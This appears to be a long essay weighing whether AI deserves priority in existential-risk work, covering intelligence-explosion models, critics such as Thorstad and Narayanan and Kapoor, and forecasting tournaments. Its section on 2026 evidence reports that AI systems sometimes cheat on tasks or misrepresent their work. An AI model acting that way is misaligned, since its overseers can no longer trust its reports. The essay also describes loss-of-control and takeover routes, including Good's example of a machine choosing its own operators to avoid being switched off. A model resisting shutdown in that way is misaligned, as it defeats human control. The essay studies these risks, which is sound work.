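# Do AI's large and unpredictable consequences justify giving it priority in existential-risk work?

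## What does it mean to give AI priority, and who argues for it?

Existential-risk research is a small field, partly academic and partly philanthropic, that studies how humanity might die out or lose its future for good. It covers threats as different as asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence. Because money and labour are short, people in the field argue about which threat should come first. Many say AI should, usually because its consequences could be larger than those of other technologies and harder to foresee.

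The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its central term, "existential risk". His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A thinning ozone layer is global but endurable, while a genocide is terminal but local. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what that life could become. The second half of that definition matters for AI because it includes disasters that leave people alive, such as a world regime that permanently blocked all further progress. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) lists four kinds of existential risk. Humanity might go extinct early, stop developing permanently, reach the height of its technology in a dismal and irreparable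 form, or reach it in good order and ruin itself afterwards.

A global catastrophe is a disaster on a world scale that, unlike an existential catastrophe, need not be permanent. Forecasting studies often set the threshold at the death of 10% of humanity. To show why permanence matters so much, Bostrom borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the deaths of the last 1% would also end all the history that might have followed.

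Bostrom then estimated the loss. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, and the planet stays habitable for another billion years, the future holds about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Expected value is the sum of the values of possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) has an expected value of 100 million lives. This figure depends on Bostrom's openly stated assumption that a life counts the same whenever it occurs. Anyone who gives future people less weight will get a far smaller number, though the lives of everyone now alive would still be at stake.

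Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is at least comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an essay by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can compete with humans on almost all cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, so a system could in principle be transformative without being general. Superintelligence usually means AI far above the human level.

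### How AI might cause an existential catastrophe

Writers on the subject describe four main ways AI could lead to existential catastrophe. The oldest worry is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend and people can no longer stop them. In Bostrom's 2002 example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The philosopher Huw Price gave a more everyday example in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), a furniture-making machine that finds it can raise its output enormously by taking over resources on which humans depend. Neither machine is hostile to anyone, whereas in the second route, misuse, people intend the harm. They might use AI to design a pathogen or carry out a cyberattack, and 80,000 Hours notes that a system good only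 at biology could be enough. Third, a small group could use AI to seize power over everyone else and keep it, which would be existential if nobody could ever undo it. Fourth, harms might accumulate without any single disaster. Bostrom used the term "whimpers" for such outcomes, in which an advanced civilisation changes gradually but irrevocably until the things people value have all but disappeared.

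### How the claim took shape

The worry is much older than the field. Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that people were creating their own successors. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing (1951) told his audience that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip us, and that at some stage we should expect them "to take control". He ended by referring to Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

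His friend I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, proposed a mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a phrase people now use for any period of very fast AI progress caused by AI systems that improve AI systems. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention humans needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

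*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, includes several of Good's later remarks. In 1970 he argued that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was worth discussing at once, because the repercussions, good or bad, would be enormous. He also saw that switching off the power might not work, because the machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, choose older men with no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. This is loss of control through small, sensible-looking steps, so the routes listed above are less separate than they seem. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that a "merely intelligent man" could hardly hope to predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device, so both parts of the present argument, that AI's consequences are large and that they are unpredictable, were in print by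 the mid-1970s.

None of this yet put AI ahead of other threats. In 2002, Bostrom listed sudden ways humanity could die out and tried to rank them roughly by probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, then nuclear war, then the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, just ahead of engineered pathogens. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion. In 2005 he became director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where researchers studied such questions until it closed in April 2024.

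In 2011 Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, who thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. Price introduced him to the cosmologist Martin Rees, and in 2012 the three of them founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

Price singled out AI because he thinks human intelligence is what lets our species dominate its surroundings, and its level has hardly changed for many thousands of years. He compares it to a mountain on which people have always lived. Other technologies change the surrounding landscape, but AI might raise a higher mountain, of a shape that nobody can yet imagine. In *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, the article in which the University of Cambridge announced the project, he gave the example of gorillas, which he said are dying out because humans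 control the environment in ways that suit humans, not because humans are hostile to them. Price admitted that no one could predict such a change with certainty, "but that's the point!" He argued that with so much at stake, people ought to understand the risks better.

That conclusion is quite modest. Price asked for "a little of our intellectual resources", and the centre also covered biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change. In his own writing, Rees gave most attention to biotechnology. A Cambridge zoologist Price met at the time was most afraid of designer bacteria and found the AI risk comparatively far-fetched, though he admitted he was no expert.

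The stronger claim, that AI comes first, is easier to find in *The Precipice* (2020) by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, the figure quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, and assigned more than half of that risk to AI.

Three years later the worry reached a much wider public. Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from an American non-profit, called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, signed it. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, although Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) records that no leader of Meta did. The statement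 placed AI alongside the other risks, not above them, which may be why people who had spent their careers on other dangers could sign too, among them the climate scientist Alan Robock and the former UN disarmament chief Angela Kane.

### The argument, and three things "priority" can mean

Put together from these sources, the case runs as follows.

1. The consequences of AI may be very large, perhaps larger than those of any earlier technology.
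2. They are hard to foresee.
3. Some of the possible outcomes are irreversible, so nobody could put a mistake right afterwards.
4. Work done now can change the odds.
5. Therefore AI deserves priority in existential-risk work.

For the fourth step, Tallinn compares the precaution to a seat belt, which is worth wearing even if a crash is unlikely and even though it occasionally makes an injury worse. Not every advocate needs all the steps. The 80,000 Hours version emphasizes the speed of the change rather than unpredictability, and adds that too few people are working on the problem.

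The argument concludes that AI should take priority over other threats, but its first four steps are only about AI. A biologist could make the same four claims about engineered pathogens: the consequences may be very large, hard to foresee and irreversible, and work now can help. To justify giving AI priority, one also has to show that AI scores higher on at least some of these counts, and that the higher score is a reason to spend more on it.

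Advocates often add that skeptics underestimate the technology. Price made a careful version of this argument in 2013, against those who thought machines would never match the human mind. He argued that biology produced intelligence using material inside our skulls that anyone can inspect, so engineers could in principle learn how to do the same. He then asked doubters how far they thought AI could progress, whether to the level of a fish or an early mammal. Wherever they drew the line, he argued, they had to explain what biology did next that no machine could do. Price conceded that the task might prove too hard, or that biology might already have reached some maximum, but he saw no good reason to count on either.

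But he also had other explanations for the neglect that have little to do with what people believe about computers. The subject sounds like science fiction, so serious researchers avoid it. People are also optimists, and caution is unfashionable. Bostrom had suggested in 2002 that people avoid the topic of extinction because it is depressing. A person might rate AI very highly and still not worry about it, just as a passenger may know exactly how dangerous cars are and still not wear a seat belt. So the charge of underestimation is a specific claim about the cause of the doubt. Even where it is true, it shows only that a doubter has a poor reason, and the five steps still need their own support.

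"Priority" also has several meanings. It can mean that AI is the risk most likely to end in existential catastrophe, as it is in Ord's estimates. It can mean that the next unit of money or labour does most good if it goes to AI. This depends on the size of the risk, but also on its neglectedness (how little effort it receives relative to its size) and tractability (how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve). When 80,000 Hours calls the challenges of AI the most pressing in the world, it means something close to this, and part of its evidence is an estimate that only a few thousand people work on the most important of them. Or "priority" can mean that AI deserves governments' attention, which is all that the 2023 statement calls for. Someone can consistently accept one of these claims and reject another. Spending more on the largest risk does little good if nobody knows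 how to reduce it, and a government may owe AI serious attention even if pandemics are the greater threat.

In late 2026, Hinton and Paul Christiano are among those pressing the claim hardest. Christiano helped introduce the technique of training AI on human ratings and, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), also advises the US government's AI standards centre. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Hinton conceded that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that we do not know how to keep it under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he hopes governments will slow development before then, and that he told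 the audience an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, much as Tallinn had told Price in the taxi.

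## Could AI change the world more than earlier technologies did?

The case for priority starts with the claim that AI's consequences may be larger than those of any earlier technology, which is a high bar. Farming fed the first cities and freed some of their people to work metal, write and govern. Steam power turned luxuries into ordinary goods and moved much of the population into towns. Output per person was roughly flat for most of human history but has grown roughly exponentially since the early 1800s. To have larger effects than these, AI would have to speed up invention in general, not just make a few industries more productive.

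### Why AI might outdo the plough and the steam engine

80,000 Hours bases its argument on AI's effect on labour. Most machines take over one narrow task and leave the rest to people. When American banks installed cash machines, the average city branch went from about 21 tellers to about 13. But branches became so much cheaper to run that banks opened more of them, and the total number of teller jobs rose. Suppose the cash machine could also run the bank's computer systems, help set its strategy and advise its customers, all for less than the staff cost. If the same system could do equivalent work in laboratories, consultancies and government, the tellers would have far fewer other jobs to move to.

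Farming and steam power both let the world support more people and let each person do more. More people had ideas and carried them out, which raised output again. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer found that growth rates over the last million years had been roughly proportional to the number of people alive, as Ord (2026) describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If a shortage of people held growth back, a machine that does people's work would remove that limit. This is the least secure step in the argument, because two revolutions are a small sample and some economists give more of the credit to institutions and culture, which AI would not automatically supply.

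The next step, copying, is better supported. An engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and train, whereas a second copy of a trained AI system needs only chips and electricity. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a company like OpenAI had enough hardware to run about seven million "digital workers" on the tasks AI was then good at. Its 90% interval ran from 400,000 to 300 million, so the figure is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. Better algorithms also let the same chips do more. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months.

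Finally, some of the copies could work on AI itself, which is the loop behind Good's intelligence explosion. Better ploughs also fed people who went on to invent things, but that loop took generations. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the software loop could be much quicker, because a company can put an improved system to work on the next one almost at once. They calculate that once AI does research at expert level, at about today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

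Not all economists who model full automation think the research loop matters most. In their literature review, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to produce it. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, explain why production matters. As long as people and machines need each other, the supply of people limits growth, however many machines there are. Once machines can replace people at every task, the economy can grow about as fast as it can add computers and robots. They estimate that rate at 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times the historical growth of world output, assuming energy keeps up. At 25% a year, the economy would double in a little over three years.

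Gross domestic product (GDP) may be a poor measure of how much AI changes the world. American farming employed most of the workforce in 1900, but it became so productive that it now makes up less than 1% of GDP, because people can only eat so much. AI could similarly transform many activities without adding much to measured output. 80,000 Hours says its argument depends on AI changing how people live, not on explosive GDP growth.

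### A model of the feedback loop

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour a given stock of chips can supply. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that A therefore grows at a rate that depends only on A itself:

dA/dt = Aⁿ

The time A takes to double is then proportional to A raised to the power 1 − n. Each doubling takes 2^(1−n) times as long as the one before, so doublings get shorter if n is above 1 and longer if n is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

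| n | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | about 20 years | growth continues but keeps slowing |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | just under 6 years | no upper limit, reached after about 7.7 years |

The last figure is the sum of the infinite series 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + ..., which comes to about 7.7, so infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time. Mathematicians call the point where that happens a singularity. The third column matters more in practice, because even if n were 0.8, AI software would become a thousand times more efficient in twenty years. If n is below 1, people would have more time to adjust, but the world might still be transformed.

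Two effects lower n and one raises it. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because they duplicate each other's work, so economists raise the amount of labour to a power, λ, that is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, and β measures how fast this happens. But every gain in A adds to the labour supply, since the same chips can then run more AI researchers. Ord shows that these effects combine to give n = 1 + λ − β, so growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, n is 1.2.

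Studies of the evidence usually report the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort, which exceeds 1 exactly when n does. Chan and colleagues rely on work by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of the ratio for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If it stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. The two are not independent, since Tom Davidson worked on both. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which draws on an earlier study of software research, treats such returns as plausible but the evidence as "not conclusive". That seems right to me, because the data come from years when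 chips also became far more plentiful, so some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to greater computing power.

Nobody expects A to reach infinity. Energy, cooling and the size of atoms all set limits, so even explosive growth will eventually slow. In 1960 researchers fitted an explosive growth curve to world population and got an infinite number of people by 2026. Thorstad (2024) uses this example as a warning in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The practical question is how far AI would advance before its growth slowed.

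Ord points out that the equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in rounds, and each round takes time. If the first round took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into four years. But if a round could never take less than a month, at most twelve would fit into a year, and no amount of progress per round would produce a singularity. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and Ord thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely to take this form, if one happens at all.

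### The part that stays slow

Partial automation may speed up work less than expected. Suppose AI makes 90 hours of a 100-hour job a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up the other ten. The 90 hours shrink to 54 minutes, so the whole job takes 10.9 hours, which is about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only ten times faster. This is the most intuitive objection to explosive growth, and it is a strong one because almost any real project includes something slow, such as a clinical trial, construction or a committee decision.

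The same arithmetic also shows how the objection could fail. If AI speeds up 99 of the 100 hours instead of 90, the job takes just under two hours and goes fifty times faster. So progress could look unimpressive for years while AI takes over most of a job, and then jump as it takes over the last few hours. People can also reorganise work to need less of the slow part. For example, training a leading model can take three months or more, but developers can keep improving a finished model without retraining it from scratch. In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and automating 5% of other research leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not overturn the result as long as tasks are automated fast enough. The result depends heavily on that condition, and as Chan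 and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

Computing power is the most likely bottleneck for AI research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that whether this bottleneck would prevent a software explosion depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. If the substitution is easy, an explosion looks possible. If it is hard, millions of AI researchers would have to wait for the same chips, and an explosion would require software to improve so readily that a fixed team of humans could already have set one off. The limited data suggest that substitution is hard if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and easy if small experiments are a good enough guide to large ones. Researchers already extrapolate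 successfully from very small models, but some methods that work at small scale fail at large scale, and the question remains open.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that AI tools are transforming engineering and research jobs, and that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff.

### Thorstad's case against a singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He rejects the claim that a long period of accelerating growth would follow, ending with machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He argues that this claim is extraordinary and so needs extraordinary evidence, not just a few suggestive considerations.

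His best evidence is that new ideas are getting harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip every two years took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Clever AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problems themselves.

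Thorstad also doubts that better hardware brings proportional gains in intelligence. The best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that small differences in ability lead to large differences in what people design, citing Turing as the example. Thorstad replies that one case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, is little evidence of whether growth would continue through many rounds.

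This is a good answer to anyone who treats an intelligence explosion as obvious, but it is less effective against the newer models, which already include the falling productivity of research. In those models, the outcome depends on whether the number of AI researchers would grow faster than the problems get harder. The drug figures cannot settle that, since pharmaceutical companies never had a workforce that doubled whenever their research succeeded. His point about transistors doesn't apply to the newer models either, because they count how much labour AI can supply, and copying a competent researcher adds labour even if the copy is no cleverer. This is why Ord suggests the name "labour explosion".

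Thorstad also argues against a much stronger claim than the premise at issue here. Transformative AI only has to match the impact of the agricultural or industrial revolution, and neither involved a thousandfold increase in intelligence. He separates the singularity from weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. Someone could therefore accept all his arguments and still expect AI to change the world more than steam power did.

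### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge the premise in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI's effects on society will arrive slowly even if AI keeps getting more capable. In slides on the essay, Narayanan divides the process into four stages: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, individuals begin to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. There is a limit to how fast each stage can happen. For example, factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to rebuild their factories around it.

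In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" but compare it to electricity and expect profound effects. Their own expectations for jobs are towards the aggressive end of what economists predict. But they deny that greater capability will let AI bypass the later stages of adoption. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. And when rivals all adopt the same tool, as in legal services, the gains may go into an arms race that leaves nobody better off.

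They also distinguish having access to AI from using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old by the field's standards, but they show how far use can lag behind what the technology can do.

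On this view, self-improvement matters much less than its advocates think. Redesigning itself does not let an AI system rewrite a regulation, win a customer's trust or get a hospital to change its routines. I find this the strongest objection to predictions of explosive effects on the whole economy. It is weaker against predictions of an explosion in AI research, because the companies that build AI systems are also their first users, so self-improvement could start before any outside customer adopts them. Narayanan and Kapoor think the field is nowhere near that kind of self-improvement, but they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

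Critics have also objected to the label. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan has described a fairly near future in which chief executives hand most of their big decisions to AI. Such a world would already have something close to AGI. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well be right, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is true. I think the comparison with electricity settles less than either side assumes. If it holds, AI will still transform society, but over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with 80,000 Hours mostly about speed, and they don't try to predict what comes after the world they describe, much as someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not have predicted computers.

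### What the evidence from 2026 shows

AI's part in building AI has grown very quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes people using chatbots for short pieces of code from 2023, then agents that write and edit whole files. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The second figure is more informative because writing code is only part of research. A researcher who spends a third of the day writing code would get at most 50% more done if that code took no time to write, which is the bottleneck calculation applied to one person.

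AI has advanced quickly in mathematics too. 80,000 Hours reports that by early 2026 several models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. When 30 leading mathematicians tried to devise problems that AI could not solve, OpenAI's o4-mini solved many of their best attempts, and it solved one PhD-level question in about ten minutes. So AI could do some work that requires advanced mathematical training, which a sceptic could reasonably have doubted a few years earlier.

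AI's record in everyday research work is more mixed. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that people have to step in where they fail. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that take experienced researchers hours or days to complete. Systems that do well on benchmarks do not always make people more productive in real work. But AI systems working alone have found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research. In some situations, AI systems also predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work.

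This unevenness may arise partly because AI does best where it can check its own answers. A proof is either valid or not, and a model can try thousands of times and learn from the attempts that succeed. Nobody can check in the same way whether a report emphasises the right thing. AI research contains both kinds of work. A system can measure whether a change makes training faster, but someone still has to decide which questions merit the computing power. Whether the feedback loop accelerates may depend on how much of the research requires that kind of judgement. AI's success at predicting which ideas will work suggests that it can supply some of it, but for now people still have to intervene.

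Effects on the wider economy are harder to find. Growiec and Prettner, who take the possibility of explosive growth seriously, wrote in April 2026 that the transformative economic effects "are yet to come". Entry-level hiring in technology has changed a great deal, but AI is not clearly the cause. People with up to a year of experience made up 15% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies in both 2019 and 2023, and the share has since fallen to 7%. The numbers come from *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a report on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, proven forecasters and the public. Some of the forecasters attributed the low share to AI and others to the state of the economy. In late 2025, the median expert expected the share to be 7.8% in 2040, so the panel foresaw neither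 a recovery nor the disappearance of junior jobs.

The lack of large effects so far is weak evidence against the premise, because both camps expect it at this stage. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades. Advocates of an intelligence explosion expect AI research to speed up first and the rest of the economy to follow. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. If that is right, the change will appear in AI companies' own records well before it appears in national statistics. Several of these researchers work at those companies, so they can see more of the evidence but also have a stake in how people interpret it.

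### Why a transformed world need not be an endangered one

Even if AI changes life more than farming or steam did, it would not follow that humanity is in danger of extinction or permanent ruin. The Industrial Revolution polluted cities, warmed the climate and helped make nuclear weapons possible, but humanity survived it and most people ended up far richer. Growiec and Prettner assume full automation in both a scenario of abundance and one of extinction. The outcome there depends on whether the AI systems' goals are compatible with human flourishing, which we cannot infer from a growth rate.

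An argument for existential risk therefore has to explain how AI's transformation of the world could lead to catastrophe, as well as show that the transformation is likely. Chan and colleagues offer several mechanisms, and the clearest concerns timing. AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and inject a vaccine. Faster progress would then favour the attacker. The same rate of change could be far less dangerous in computer security, where defence might keep pace because both sides work at the speed of software.

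Thorstad sets out what would still need to be shown if there is no singularity. With slower growth, rival projects and governments would have time to react, so one AI system would find it harder to gain power over everyone else. It would also be harder to explain how AI systems with less extreme abilities could destroy humanity. He points out that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not do so, so it is not enough to show that AI systems could steal money, manipulate people or set off weapons. And if the danger is far away, later generations may be better placed to deal with it because they will know more about the technology. Answering the first two points requires a more detailed account of how a catastrophe would happen. The third depends on a long delay, and is much weaker if AI automates its own research within a few years.

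AI could also be catastrophic without changing most of the economy, for example if someone misused a system that was good only at biology. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about offices and factories still has to assess that risk separately. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that their views on the economy and on safety rest on largely different arguments, and that a reader can consistently accept one without the other.

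## How unpredictable have AI's progress and effects been?

The argument for priority also assumes that AI's consequences are hard to foresee. It may be hard to predict what AI systems will be able to do, how a system will behave once it is running, or what society will do with it. Someone can be right about one of these and wrong about another. For example, a doctor in 2016 who expected software to become good at reading X-rays would have been right, but might still have misjudged how many radiologists hospitals would need.

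The evidence is uneven across capabilities, behaviour and social effects. Forecasters have made hundreds of dated, numerical predictions about capabilities, which anyone can compare with what happened. The evidence on behaviour comes mostly from laboratory tests and incident reports, and hardly anyone wrote down a probability beforehand. Forecasts of social effects exist, but few can be checked yet, and those few concern outcomes far from extinction, such as company revenue.

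### What forecasters expected in 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of discussion and could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether good short-range forecasters hold distinctive views about the long run.

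The tournament is best known for its estimates of catastrophe by 2100, which nobody can check yet. But by mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The table gives the probabilities that participants assigned to four AI results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
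| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecaster who gives something a 9% chance has not necessarily made a mistake if it happens, since such things should happen about one time in eleven. Four unlikely results together are stronger evidence of a mistake. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would occur, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But all four resulted from the same general progress in language models, so the forecasters probably made one large mistake about the speed of that progress rather than four separate ones.

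The forecasters who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts had expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

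Individual participants did not forecast more accurately than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the mix of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen. It would therefore be a stretch to conclude that extending current trends would have predicted AI's progress accurately. Participants' accuracy also had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk, so we cannot use the results to decide whose estimates of catastrophe to trust.

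### A larger panel and a disputed question

The same institute began LEAP, its panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, including much-cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. For questions about quantities, each person gives a range as well as a best guess, so the researchers can separate individual uncertainty from disagreement between people. Among the experts, uncertainty and disagreement each account for about half of the total variation in forecasts.

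Experts with access to much the same facts disagreed a good deal about AI's effects. For example, the top quarter expected most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, while the bottom quarter expected less than 10%.

One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would then choose each description as the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the report wrongly presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), compares this to confusing a candidate's share of the vote with the chance of winning, since a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote may be very likely to win. The institute corrected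 the wording in December 2025.

The post's original complaint was about the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI does about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes. Respondents who expected less progress had no slower scenario to choose, and the description might have nudged them towards expecting more. One of the report's authors replied that the slow scenario was the "best matching" choice for anyone who expected slower progress, and that some panelists thought it had already arrived.

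The complaint about the design still seems fair, regardless of what AI did later. But the slow scenario also assumed that AI would rarely find new, workable solutions to difficult problems, and within a year that assumption looked far too cautious in mathematics.

### The forecasts meet 2026

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, another by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. The median forecast for this happening by 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

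AI settled two of the Millennium Prize Problems in 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that the equations describing how fluids flow can break down, which resolved the Navier–Stokes problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, building on a strategy that two Spanish mathematicians had developed. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

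The LEAP question is technically still open because it depends on recognition by the Clay Institute, which waits at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland points this out in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, and he had put the chance for 2027 at 2% for that reason alone. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute has not decided whether to pay, and that its president, Martin Bridson, has said the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era". Some of the low forecasts for 2030 may therefore reflect doubts that the institute would recognise a proof in time. A 60% chance by 2040 also allowed for a proof before then.

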